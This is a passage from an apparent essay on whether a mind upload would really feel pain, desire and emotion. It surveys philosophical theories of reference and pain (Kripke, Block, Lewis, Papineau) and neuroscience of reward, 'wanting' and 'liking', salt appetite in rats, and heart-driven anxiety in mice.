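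He used this point against the *identity theory*, which holds that pain is a type of brain state. Philosophers usually take the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, as their example of that state, though the real neurology is more complicated. If pain is C-fibre firing, then neither could exist without the other, just as there couldn't be water without H₂O. Yet people seem able to imagine pain without C-fibre firing. Someone who claims to imagine heat without moving molecules may actually be imagining something else that causes the sensation of heat. That explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that causes the sensation of pain has caused pain.

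*The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (Block 2002) draws a similar contrast, though Block still expects experience to have a physical basis. The liquid on Twin Earth isn't water, because its composition is different, but Martian experience would still be experience even if it had a different physical basis from ours. Block writes that "if it feels like phenomenality, it is phenomenality", using "phenomenality" to mean felt character.

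This weakens the comparison with Gal's engine. Suppose an upload had a feeling that came from a new process but felt exactly like Carol's elation. On the water model it would not be real elation, but it is hard to see what Carol would have lost. She presumably wants to keep the feeling, and she cannot learn from a theory about words whether a different process would produce it. Torekp's argument therefore rests mostly on the unsupported claim that radically different processes bring radically different feelings.

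Kripke's point applies less clearly to desire. People can have a desire without feeling anything at the time, and they can be wrong about what they want. So the nature of desire might be hidden from the people who have it, as the nature of water was hidden from people in 1750. According to the reward theory of desire, that nature is found in the brain's reward system.

### How children might latch on to mental states

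Michael and MacLeod apply the causal theory to concepts such as belief, desire, intention and emotion, in response to *eliminativism*. Eliminativism is the view that everyday psychology is a false theory and that its words, including "belief" and "desire", probably refer to nothing. Michael and MacLeod point out that the second claim follows from the first only if the words refer by description. On a causal theory, "desire" can refer to a real state even if much of what people say about desire is false.

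In their account, infants' bodily responses to other people take the place of a dubbing. These responses include mimicry, following someone's gaze, and emotional contagion (catching someone else's emotion). The responses work like scientific instruments, which keep researchers in contact with a phenomenon they don't yet understand. To fix reference, a response has to appear early, last long enough for the child to build on it, and lead the child to treat it as information about an unseen state.

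Emotional contagion fits this description fairly well. Newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, and adults catch one another's moods. By about nine months, an infant who sees a caregiver look at an object with fear treats the object as dangerous. Imitation develops in a similar way. At 18 months, children can complete an action that an adult tried and failed to finish, which suggests that they follow the adult's intentions as well as the adult's movements.

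The account gives torekp a plausible history for a word such as "fear" in which the frightened people are all human, but it doesn't show that the word excludes uploads. Michael and MacLeod allow that the infant's responses may at first detect only outward signs of a mental state, and a reconstruction with a convincing cry would set off the same responses.

Whether the concept of distress would apply to that reconstruction depends partly on the version of the causal theory. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, someone who mistakes wolves for dogs still has a concept of dogs, since wolves trigger it only because dogs do. Similarly, a crying upload might trigger the concept of distress only because crying people do, in which case the concept would not apply to the upload. But this follows only if the upload's state and the human state are different kinds of thing, which the two sides dispute.

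Michael and MacLeod's account is also about how people keep track of *other* people's minds. A child could learn to refer to her mother's fear this way, but Carol's worry is about how her own fear feels.

### Words that name a causal role

Functionalists think "pain" works more like "sleeping pill" than like "water". A pill is a sleeping pill if it has some property that causes sleep. Block calls the specific property that causes it, such as being a barbiturate, a *realizer*. For functionalists, "pain" names the role of a state that is caused by injury and makes the creature wince and avoid the cause. On this view, C-fibre firing may be only the realizer in humans.

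An upload with a state that had the right causes and effects would then feel pain by definition, even though the mechanism producing that state had been rebuilt. How much this reassures Carol depends on which causes and effects belong to the role. Some functionalists include only what common sense knows about pain, while others include whatever scientific psychology discovers. Block imagines psychologists finding that pain raises the perceived pitch of sounds. If that effect belongs to the role, a reconstruction whose supposed pain left perceived pitch unchanged would lack human pain. As theorists add more effects to the role, a system has to resemble the brain more closely to fill it, and the role theory gets closer to torekp's position.

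Block uses the pitch example to argue against the common-sense version. Defining pain by its familiar effects might explain why pain makes people say "ouch", but the change in pitch would need a separate explanation. He sees no good reason why familiar effects should need a different kind of explanation from unfamiliar ones.

### Mad pain and Martian pain

David Lewis, another American philosopher, wanted to combine the role theory with the identity theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* describes this as the starting point of his work on the mind. Lewis's 1980 article "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" tests any such theory against two imaginary beings who feel pain.

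The madman is a human who feels pain just as other people do, but his pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to prevent it. The role theory implies that he is not in pain, because his state has the wrong causes and effects.

Lewis's Martian reacts to injury as people do, but he has a hydraulic mind. When someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid, and this makes him groan and pull away. The identity theory implies that he is not in pain, because he has no C-fibres. Lewis thought a credible theory should allow for both kinds of pain.

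Lewis defines pain relative to a population. A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the typical causes and effects of pain whenever a member of that population is in it. For human beings this state is C-fibre firing, and for Martians it is the inflation of cavities in their feet. An individual is in pain if and only if they are in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. The Martian is in pain because the cavities in his feet are inflated and the appropriate population is Martians. The madman is in pain because his C-fibres are firing and the appropriate population is human beings, in whom C-fibre firing normally has the causes and effects of pain.

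"Pain" on this theory is a little like "the mayor", which picks out different people in different towns. To know who the mayor is, one has to know which town is in question. Lewis gave four criteria for choosing the population:

1. It is the human population, since "pain" is our word.
2. The individual belongs to it.
3. The individual is not exceptional within it.
4. It is a natural kind, such as a species.

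Lewis didn't explain exactly how to weigh these criteria. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, infers from the examples that they count roughly equally, so the appropriate population is the one that meets the most criteria.

### Is an upload an unusual human?

Suppose engineers reconstruct Carol from records. Whenever her new body touches something hot, the program enters a state with no counterpart in a human brain, and this state makes her cry out and pull away. The appropriate population could be humans or other uploads of the same design. The following table shows the results of Alward's method, with Carol added in the last two rows.

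| Individual | Criteria that each population meets | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Martian | Humans: 1, 4. Martians: 2, 3, 4 | Martians |
| Human madman | Humans: 1, 2, 4. Similar madmen: 2, 3 | Humans |
| Mad Martian | Humans: 1, 4. Martians: 2, 4. Mad Martians: 2, 3 | Three-way tie |
| Reconstructed Carol, if she is still human | Humans: 1, 2, 4. Similar uploads: 2, 3 | Humans |
| Reconstructed Carol, if she is no longer human | Humans: 1, 4. Similar uploads: 2, 3 | Tie |

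If Carol is still human, though a very unusual one, the flame doesn't hurt her no matter how loudly she screams, because pain for humans is C-fibre firing and she has no C-fibres. If the appropriate population is similar uploads, the flame does hurt her, because her new state plays the role of pain in all of them.

The choice of population may matter less for an emulation. If the human state is a pattern of activity among neurons, an emulation can reproduce it and be in pain whichever population it belongs to. If the state has to occur in living cells, an emulation that counts as human lacks it, just as the reconstruction does, and so is not in pain.

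Giving criteria 1 and 3 less weight than the others could break the ties, but Alward shows that this leads to a contradiction. He compares human beings with a wider biological group in which C-fibre firing normally has the effects it has in the madman. Both populations meet criteria 2 and 4, so the madman keeps his pain only if criterion 1 outweighs criterion 3. But an intelligent robot belongs with robots of the same design only if criterion 3 outweighs criterion 1. An upload that is no longer human is in the same position as the robot.

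The first upload of a new design might be the only member of its population. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) discusses how to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of someone called Karl from the physical facts about him. It would be right to consider Karl alone if he were a unique being, but not given that he is human. By that reasoning, one could identify a unique upload's desires from what its own states do. But Block reports that, for Lewis, an alien with no determinate population is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

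In *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide, and a Materialistic Trilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2011) objects that Lewis makes pain depend on facts outside the sufferer. A madman desperate to end his pain could kill all the people who aren't mad. He would then no longer be exceptional, so his state would no longer count as pain, even though nothing in his brain had changed. Reproduction could have the same effect. In Carol's case, the flame might begin to hurt her because a company had launched a million uploads of the same design.

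A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post replied that an extinct population can still be the appropriate one, just as a prototype car without seatbelts is an unusual example of its model even if the manufacturer goes bankrupt before building another. Schwitzgebel answered that pain would then depend on history, even if that history had left no trace in the creature's nervous system. On the commenter's view, an upload's pain would still depend on something outside the upload.

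In the closing pages of "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", which he reprinted in 1983 with a postscript, Lewis insists that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing. His theory of which states are pain is therefore also a theory of how they feel, not only of what the word "pain" refers to. This implies that reclassifying Carol could stop a burn from hurting, which is hard to believe. Schwitzgebel argues that the alternatives are bizarre too, since a materialist who rejects Lewis's answer has to give up either mad pain or Martian pain. For uploads, giving up mad pain seems the smallest sacrifice, because an upload that behaves as the person did isn't a case of mad pain.

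### Concepts formed by having an experience

Kripke's argument relied on the apparent possibility of pain without C-fibres. Many materialists reply that people can think about the same thing using either physical concepts or *phenomenal concepts*. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* describes phenomenal concepts as concepts for thinking about our own experiences, with few or no logical connections to our physical concepts. A person can therefore imagine pain without C-fibre firing even if the two are identical.

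Block illustrates the idea with a cramp in his leg. He can think of it as "this sudden involuntary muscle contraction", or he can attend to how it feels and think "this". Both thoughts are about the same cramp. He gives a similar account of Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's imaginary neuroscientist, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out. Block thinks she has gained a new concept of an experience she already knew about.

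Lewis denied that Mary gains any information. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, doesn't know what it is like, and chemistry lessons won't help. He argued that the first taste gives them abilities rather than information. They can now recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether they would want a second helping. He compared this to a machine that stores facts and also makes a template of every pattern it is shown. A full description of a new pattern doesn't give the machine a template for it, but may still contain all the information about the pattern.

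A commenter on *On desiring subjective states (post 3 of 3)* had similarly set out to learn echolocation, finding one's way by listening to echoes, to discover how it felt, and couldn't imagine the feeling beforehand. On either account, Carol is in the same position with an upload's unfamiliar emotions. Someone who has never seen gold can learn the word from an expert, but nobody can give Carol the ability to imagine a feeling she has never had. She could still refer to it indirectly, perhaps by torekp's method of pointing to the upload's construction and behaviour together.

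Phenomenal concepts also change how the causal theory applies to Carol. She can fix the reference of "elation" by attending to her own elation, without needing samples in other people. She thereby picks out something in a human brain, but whether it is the cells, the algorithm or the role is as unclear to her as it was to the people who learned the word from others.

### Block's android

Block doubts that anyone can yet tell whether a being that shares our everyday psychology but is built differently feels anything. His example is a modified version of Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Data matches people in every causal relation that common sense recognises among what happens to them, their mental states and their behaviour. For example, he moans when something happens that would make a person moan in pain. But he needn't match people in ways that only a laboratory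 would reveal, and his silicon circuits have no more in common with a human brain than a toaster does. He is therefore closer to a radical reconstruction than to an emulation, which would also reproduce many of the laboratory findings.

Data's resemblance to people is some reason to think that he is conscious, but further discoveries could cancel it. For example, nobody feels the process that regulates the pituitary gland. If the same mechanism made Data moan, his moaning would be weaker evidence of pain. Block stipulates that nothing like this is true of Data, and he doesn't think that unfamiliar circuits are enough to conclude that Data feels nothing.

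A science of consciousness might seem able to settle the matter, but it has to begin with creatures that researchers already know to be conscious, namely people and animals with similar brains. Block considers a law that holds across the human senses:

perceived intensity = (stimulus intensity)^*n*

The exponent *n* differs from one sense to another. If Data's responses didn't follow this law, researchers might conclude that he has no experiences, or that the law describes human brains rather than experience in general. To choose between these conclusions, they would first have to know whether Data was conscious. Block thinks that people currently have no idea what evidence would justify a firm belief either way, though he allows that this may change.

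One objection is that feelings help to cause human behaviour, so the same behaviour in Data must have the same cause. Block replies with the example of two computers that run the same computation, one electronically and the other with moving fluid. The fluid helps to cause the hydraulic computer's behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the electronic computer contains fluid. Torekp makes a similar point about Gal's engine.

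The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that people attribute consciousness mainly on the basis of physical likeness. They are confident that a baby is conscious even though it behaves very differently from an adult, but they would have little reason to think the same of a robot that behaved exactly like the baby. He concluded that the android Data isn't conscious. Block agrees that physical likeness matters, but notes that experience might have one physical basis in people and another in androids, or might depend on the organisation they share. Nobody can currently confirm either possibility, but Block doesn't count that as evidence against them. If a court tried to rule on these grounds that Data isn't conscious, he could reply that he can't check whether the judges are conscious either.

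Block believes that consciousness depends on biology and not just on information processing, and he admits that the problem is as serious for his own view as for anyone else's. If a reconstructed Carol said she felt fine, her family would have some reason to believe her, but on Block's account they couldn't know whether it was true.

### Could the question have no answer?

The British philosopher David Papineau thinks that Block is looking for a fact that may not exist. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, he argues that science won't be able to identify any specific material property with being in pain. He attributes this to the vagueness of our concepts of experience, not to a definite fact that science can't reach.

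*No way into Moggy's mind*, a Times Higher Education review of Papineau's book *Thinking about Consciousness*, reports that his favourite comparison is with his own baldness. It is vague whether he is bald, and counting his hairs wouldn't help, because "bald" has no exact cut-off. Papineau holds that, in the same way, nothing in how people have used the word "pain" settles whether it applies to a silicon *doppelgänger*, a being with the same structure as a person in pain but made of different material, and that even an omniscient God couldn't decide. Since a doppelgänger shares the person's structure, the vagueness would affect faithful emulations as well as reconstructions.

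Block replies that people can usually remove this kind of vagueness by deciding how to use the word. For example, once chemists choose whether to count a liquid made with heavy hydrogen as water, there is nothing left to find out. But if people decided to use "conscious" so narrowly that it excluded Data, they could still wonder whether what he has feels the same as what they have. Block accepts that some creatures, perhaps fish, may be borderline cases of consciousness, but he denies that our inability to find out about Data makes Data a borderline case.

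A defender of Papineau could answer that "feels the same" is as vague as "conscious", and that Block has therefore only restated the question. Block's reply is most convincing to those who already agree with him that there can be facts about experience beyond those about structure and behaviour. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) also criticises Papineau's position, concluding that his argument fails to establish the vagueness he claims. Papineau has since taken the idea further with Brown in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, which examines the dispute between physicalists who believe in phenomenal consciousness and those who deny that it exists, and argues that the two camps agree entirely about what reality is made of.

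If Papineau is right, there may be no true answer to whether an upload's love would feel like Carol's, and she would have to decide about uploading on other grounds.

### Verdicts on three copies

Suppose three copies of Carol each touch a flame, cry out and pull away. One is a biological duplicate, one a faithful emulation and one a radical reconstruction. The theories imply the following about whether each copy is in pain.

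| Theory | Biological duplicate | Faithful emulation | Radical reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theory, if "pain" refers to a process in living cells | Yes | No | No |
| Causal theory, if "pain" refers to an algorithm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Role theory, using common sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Role theory, using scientific psychology | Yes | Yes, if detailed enough | Probably not |
| Mixed theory, if she counts as human | Yes | Only if human pain is a pattern that silicon can reproduce | No |
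| Mixed theory, if uploads are their own population | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Block | Yes | Nobody can yet know | Nobody can yet know |
| Papineau | Yes | No definite answer | Probably no definite answer |

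## How brains produce desire and emotion

Whichever theory of reference is right, the builders of an upload would need to know what happens in a brain when a person wants something or is afraid. Neuroscientists can describe parts of this in detail. But to look for desires in a brain, they need some idea of what counts as one, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Rival accounts of desire

On the most widely held account, a desire is a disposition to act. In the usual version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), people desire a thing if they are disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to bring it about. If Carol wants a mango, she is disposed to look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend. She can have this disposition even while she is asleep or too busy to act on it. On this account, an upload disposed to do all the same things would have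 the same desire, however it worked inside.

One complaint is that this account counts people as having desires they don't have. A nervous tennis player may become disposed to serve in the way she believes will lose her the point, though she doesn't want to lose it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, but gets no pleasure from this and can't give a reason for it. Pober (2024) remarks in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that the man doesn't seem to want the radios on. The account may also miss some desires, such as a person's wish that she had never been born, which no action could fulfill.

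Other philosophers define desire by pleasure. On their account, Carol wants a mango if she is disposed to be pleased when it seems to her that she has one and displeased when it seems that she doesn't. Galen Strawson supports this view with imaginary creatures that can't act but still have feelings about what happens. If sunshine delights them and rain makes them miserable, it is natural to say they want sunshine. On this account, an upload that fetched mangoes but took no pleasure in having them wouldn't want them. The usual objection is that pleasure seems to result from getting what one wants, in which case it can't be the wanting itself.

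Some accounts count a state as a desire if it has enough of the usual features, such as leading to action, bringing pleasure and drawing attention to reasons for getting what is desired. An upload's state could then lack one or two of these and still be a desire, but nobody has said exactly how many are enough.

Timothy Schroeder treats the nature of desire as something people have to discover, much as causal theorists treat the nature of water. He looks for whatever causes the actions, pleasures and thoughts that people associate with wanting, and finds it in the *reward system*, a group of brain structures that release the chemical dopamine. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo had already identified the same structures by the same method, and concluded that the release of dopamine is pleasure and that episodes of pleasure are desires. Schroeder thinks pleasure is only one of the system's effects,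 and that the system's own work is a kind of unconscious learning. In his view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive that learning. The evidence favours Schroeder on pleasure, since some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats deprived of the system still seem to enjoy tastes.

Pober explains how the learning works. The system keeps track of two amounts, the reward that is arriving now and the reward that it predicted for this moment, and compares them:

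prediction error = reward received − reward expected

Suppose Carol tries a new café. Her reward system predicts a coffee worth 5 and she gets one worth 8. The error is +3, so the system raises the value it stores for that café's coffee, and she becomes more likely to go back. If the coffee is worth only 2, the error is −3 and she becomes less likely to return.

These signals last only a moment, but Carol can want coffee for years. Schroeder therefore identifies her desire with a lasting arrangement in the system, which ensures that any thought or perception of coffee will contribute to a learning signal. Pober compares this arrangement to a light bulb that is wired to a switch and remains in place when the light is off.

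Pober thinks Schroeder and his co-author Nomy Arpaly chose the wrong one of the two amounts. His example is Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and feels sick at the thought of them. She tries some out of politeness and loves them. If a desire is a readiness to treat something as a reward when it arrives, Marge wanted frog legs before she tasted them, which sounds wrong. Pober identifies desires with what the system *expects* to be rewarding, so on his theory Marge's desire begins after the first bite. The difference matters for addiction, because addicts' reward systems overestimate how rewarding the drug will be. On Pober's theory, this overestimate changes what the addict desires, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder's theory treats it as a mistaken prediction that leaves the addict's desires unchanged.

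Reward theories have the odd consequence that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, missing them or doing anything about them, as long as it learned in the right way. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that Schroeder conflates two senses of "reward", which his argument needs to be the same. In ordinary speech a reward is something a person deserves or has worked for, while in learning theory it is whatever sets off a certain kind of learning.

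The theory would allow an upload to have desires without a biological brain, but only if it used reward learning. Pober notes that scientists define the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the calculation that connects them, so a silicon version could qualify. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, goes further and argues that some existing kinds of learning program could plausibly have desires without being conscious. But under the theory, an upload that reached for mangoes because of a fixed list of rules, with no reward learning, wouldn't want them, however convincing its behaviour was.

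### Doing something willingly without being drawn to it

An upload could also do everything Carol would do and yet find nothing appealing. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) distinguishes two senses of "want". People want something in the *behavioural* sense if they are disposed to try to get it. They want it in the *genuine-attraction* sense if it appeals to them and they look forward to it with some enthusiasm.

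Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man has worked indoors all morning and longs for a walk in the country. Then a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who depends on his company, and he goes to visit him with a sinking heart. He chose freely, so in one sense he most wanted to make the visit. But he could truthfully say that he didn't want to go at all. Heathwood thinks both statements are true because "want" has a different meaning in each.

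The strength of a behavioural desire depends on what the person would choose, while the strength of an attraction depends on how much the thing appeals to them. The man had a stronger behavioural desire to visit than to walk, but the walk appealed to him much more, so an observer who recorded only his choices would get his attractions wrong.

Heathwood says that attraction and behavioural desire plainly feel different. He thinks the feeling in attraction is part of how the person relates to the thing, not an addition to a behavioural desire. If he is right, engineers couldn't build the behavioural part first and add the appeal afterwards, the way Fuller offers to add engine noise to a fuel-cell car.

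He also argues that people benefit only from getting what attracts them. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined giving someone a lifetime's supply of a drug that brings no pleasure but makes them wake up every morning with a strong desire for another dose. This person satisfies an extra desire every day but is no better off. By the same reasoning, an upload whose desires were all behavioural could get everything it pursued without its life going any better.

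### "Wanting" and "liking" in the brain

Neuroscientists have found a related division in the brain, although it doesn't match Heathwood's exactly. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, argues that dopamine mainly produces motivation, rather than pleasure, as many neuroscientists thought for years. He calls this motivation "wanting" and the pleasure of getting something "liking". In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) explains that the quotation marks distinguish these underlying brain processes from conscious feelings, which often accompany them but may not.

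"Wanting", which Berridge calls *incentive salience*, makes a thing, or a signal that predicts it, stand out and attract the animal. Researchers measure it by how eagerly an animal approaches something and how hard it will work for it. They measure "liking" by the animal's reactions to tastes. A rat given sugar sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, and a rat given something nasty gapes and shakes its head. Human babies and other primates react in similar ways, which is some evidence that these reactions reflect pleasure and disgust.

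Experimenters can change "wanting" without changing "liking". *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on pleasure, describes studies in which rats with raised dopamine ran faster towards sweet rewards, ate more and worked harder for food. Lowering or blocking dopamine had the opposite effect. Neither change reliably altered the animals' "liking" reactions. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) studied rats that had lost their dopamine, and similarly argued that dopamine makes rewards attractive but is not responsible for the pleasure they give or for learning about them. This conflicts with the reward theory of desire, which relies on dopamine as a learning signal, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

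Tan describes an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, made rats eat eagerly, though their faces showed no sign that they enjoyed the food. Something similar seems to happen in people. In a 1991 study of heroin users in hospital, participants pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get small doses of morphine that they had rated as worthless. They wouldn't do this for salt water, so hoping for a drug doesn't explain their effort.

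"Liking" depends on smaller areas, which Berridge's group calls hedonic hotspots. One lies in the front half of the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens, a structure near the base of the forebrain that also receives dopamine. Certain drugs applied there make pleasant tastes more pleasant. A brain emulation therefore has to reproduce at least two partly separate systems accurately. If it copied the dopamine system but missed the hotspots, the upload might seek its favourite foods without enjoying them.

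"Wanting" differs from behavioural desire, and "liking" from attraction. Gosling's man has a behavioural desire to visit his acquaintance, but he goes out of duty and isn't drawn to the visit as a rat is drawn to sugar. Attraction is directed at things a person doesn't have yet, whereas "liking" is mainly a reaction to something already in the mouth. "Wanting" is one ingredient of human desire, and according to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, it can be unconscious and needn't have a goal or be pleasant.

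### Rats that craved what disgusted them

If desires were records of past pleasures, someone building an upload could copy them by copying the records. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this idea by checking whether an animal could suddenly crave salt after only ever finding it disgusting. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the 1998 review.)

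Researchers trained 12 female rats in a chamber with metal levers that slid out of the walls. One lever always came out with a sound and was followed by a squirt of 9% salt water, about three times as salty as seawater, through a tube into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came out with a different sound and was followed by sugar water. A third lever was followed by nothing. The liquid arrived whatever the rats did. They soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared.

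After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs one night. One made them lose sodium in their urine, and the other imitated a hormone that the body releases when sodium runs low. By the next day, the rats had a strong appetite for salt for the first time in their lives. The researchers then presented the levers without any liquid, so that no rat could discover that salt now tasted good.

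The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared after the injections. Within seconds they sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and they pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. One rat went to the spot before the lever had come out. The rats' behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections hadn't made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. Over 80% of the rats also made "liking" faces at the salt lever, although they had no salt in their mouths.

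Later that day the researchers let the rats taste the salt again. Positive facial reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and disgust reactions fell by more than half. Overnight, the rats drank nearly eight times as much of a weaker salt solution as usual. After five days with free access to salt, their salt balance was back to normal and the lever attracted them much less. They had not tasted the 9% solution in the meantime, so they can't have learned to dislike it again.

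To find the brain activity behind the change, Robinson and Berridge examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. In rats that met the salt lever while short of sodium, Fos was about 1,700% higher than in rats in a normal state in the part of the nucleus accumbens that contains the hedonic hotspot. It was more than 450% higher in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons begin. Sodium loss without the lever had smaller effects in fewer places. The groups were small, and the reported increase in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, could easily have been due to chance.

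### How the brain works out a desire

Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain computes the pull of a signal afresh each time the animal meets it, from what the animal has learned and the state its body is in. They use an equation from a 2009 paper, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which in simplified notation is:

pull now = (*r* + log *κ*) + *γV*

Here *r* is the value the animal has learned for the signal, and *κ* (kappa) represents the present state of the body and brain. *V* is the value of what the animal expects to happen next, and *γ* reduces the weight of events further in the future.

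If we ignore *V* and the salt lever has a learned value of −3, the pull is −3 plus the natural logarithm of *κ*. When the body is in the same state as during training, *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull is −3 and the rat backs away. If sodium loss raises *κ* to 150, the logarithm is about 5. The pull becomes −3 + 5, or about 2, and the rat approaches. The learned value is still −3, so the rat backs away again once its body recovers. Multiplying −3 by *κ* instead couldn't make the rat approach, because the result would be negative however large *κ* became.

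The equation is incomplete, because a single number for the state of the body would raise the pull of every lever, and only the salt lever changed. The rats must have remembered that this lever meant *saltiness*, and their brains must have connected saltiness with the shortage of sodium. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rats needed a memory of the taste itself, separate from any memory of how good or bad it was. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a different model, which includes a term for how far the body is from its proper balance. In this kind of model, a mouthful of salt is rewarding when it brings the body closer to balance and unpleasant when it takes the body further away, while sugar does not change the sodium level.

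The role of dopamine is also less certain than the Fos results suggest, because Fos shows which neurons were active but not what their activity caused. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that inactivating the nucleus accumbens reduced the animals' motivation for salt, but blocking only the dopamine receptors there had no effect on it. Dopamine may act elsewhere in this case, or other chemicals may produce the motivation, so the explanation for the behaviour of Robinson and Berridge's rats is much less well established than the behaviour itself.

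In earlier experiments, rats that had learned to perform an action to get salt often didn't perform it more when they first became short of sodium. They had to taste the salt again before they changed. Robinson and Berridge think the instant change needs a distinct signal, like the lever, that can itself become attractive. Salt hunger is also an ancient appetite that wild animals often need, so the rats' instant change doesn't show that a person's wish to finish a degree can reverse overnight.

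Even so, the experiment is hard to explain if desires come only from past rewards. Marge came to want frog legs after she had tasted and enjoyed them, whereas the rats wanted salt before they had ever enjoyed it. Pober can say that the rats' reward systems predicted a reward, but a prediction based only on past tastings would have been of something revolting, so the prediction must also have depended on the state of the body. Pober describes how information from inside the body enters the calculation of the reward received, and the salt experiment suggests that it also enters the calculation of the reward expected.

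A complete record of one rat's behaviour during training would show it avoiding the salt lever every time. A program built to fit this record perfectly could still predict that the rat would avoid the lever on the day the rat rushed to it. To predict this correctly, the program would need the lever's learned value, the memory of the taste, the state of the rat's body and some way to combine them.

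### Emotions as internal states

The American neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs also treat emotion functionally. They describe an emotion as an internal brain state that certain situations cause, and that in turn causes many changes at once in behaviour, thought and the body. They treat conscious feelings as a separate matter, so that researchers can look for emotions in animals that can't report feelings.

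To recognise emotions, researchers look for general properties that set them apart from reflexes. An emotion varies in intensity, as when unease turns into terror while a growling dog comes closer. It has a *valence*, meaning it is positive or negative. It persists after its cause has gone, so a person's heart may still pound once the dog is out of sight. It also generalises to other situations, so the same person then jumps when a door slams. The knee-jerk reflex has none of these properties. It stops at once and does not affect how the person reacts to anything else.

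A radical reconstruction of Carol could have a state with all of these properties. On this account it would have an emotion, but that alone wouldn't show whether the emotion felt like hers. The builders of an emulation could also check for these properties. If a model of her brain went calm the moment the dog disappeared, it would have failed to reproduce a feature of fear, even if it ran from the dog exactly as she did.

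### What the body contributes

Emotions cause many changes outside the brain, and the brain monitors them through *interoception*, the sensing of the body's internal condition, such as a pounding heart or a full stomach. Signals from the body reach the brain through the blood as well as along nerves.

Salt hunger shows how signals carried in the blood can produce desire. When sodium runs low, levels of the hormones aldosterone and angiotensin II rise. Robinson and Berridge explain that aldosterone acts on neurons in parts of the amygdala and neighbouring areas, and in the nucleus of the solitary tract, a relay station at the back of the brain. Angiotensin II acts on the subfornical organ, which is also involved in thirst. Dopamine and opioid signalling in the reward system then change. Because the craving begins with a chemical shortage in the body, a model of the brain that received no hormones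 would never have it.

Nerves from the heart and the gut also carry signals to the brain, largely through the nucleus of the solitary tract. More than a century ago, some psychologists proposed that these signals play a major role in emotion. On their view, trembling helps cause fear as well as resulting from it. The idea was hard to test because drugs and electrical devices that speed up the heart tend to have other effects too.

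Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a cleaner method in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*. They used a virus to give the heart muscle cells of mice a light-sensitive protein. Each mouse wore a small vest that flashed light through the skin of its chest, making the heart beat in time with the flashes. The researchers drove the heart at 900 beats per minute for half a second, let it beat naturally for a second and a half, and repeated the cycle. Control mice wore the same vest but lacked the protein, so the light had no effect on their hearts.

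The racing heart didn't seem to be unpleasant in itself. In a chamber with two halves, mice spent as much time in the half where the light sped up their hearts as in the other. They also reacted normally to a hot surface. But on a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones, they spent less time on the exposed arms than the control mice did, and they kept away from the middle of an open arena. Mice usually avoid exposed places when they are anxious.

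Another test used thirsty mice that had learned to press a lever for water. With no danger present, the mice with racing hearts pressed as often as the control mice. When one press in ten brought a mild electric shock instead of water, the mice with racing hearts pressed less often, and three of the eight didn't finish the session. The control mice cut back only when 30% of presses brought shocks. Irregular pacing at 660 beats per minute, within a mouse's normal range, had no effect on behaviour in the maze or the arena, so the speed of the heartbeat seems to matter, not just the external pacing.

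Hsueh and colleagues traced the effect to the posterior insula, a part of the cortex that receives information about the body. Its neurons became more active when the heart raced. The researchers then silenced the area with another light while they sped up the heart. All six of these mice finished the session that included shocks, compared with one of six mice whose insula kept working. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex didn't help. Silencing the insula didn't calm mice whose hearts were beating normally, so it didn't simply make the animals braver.

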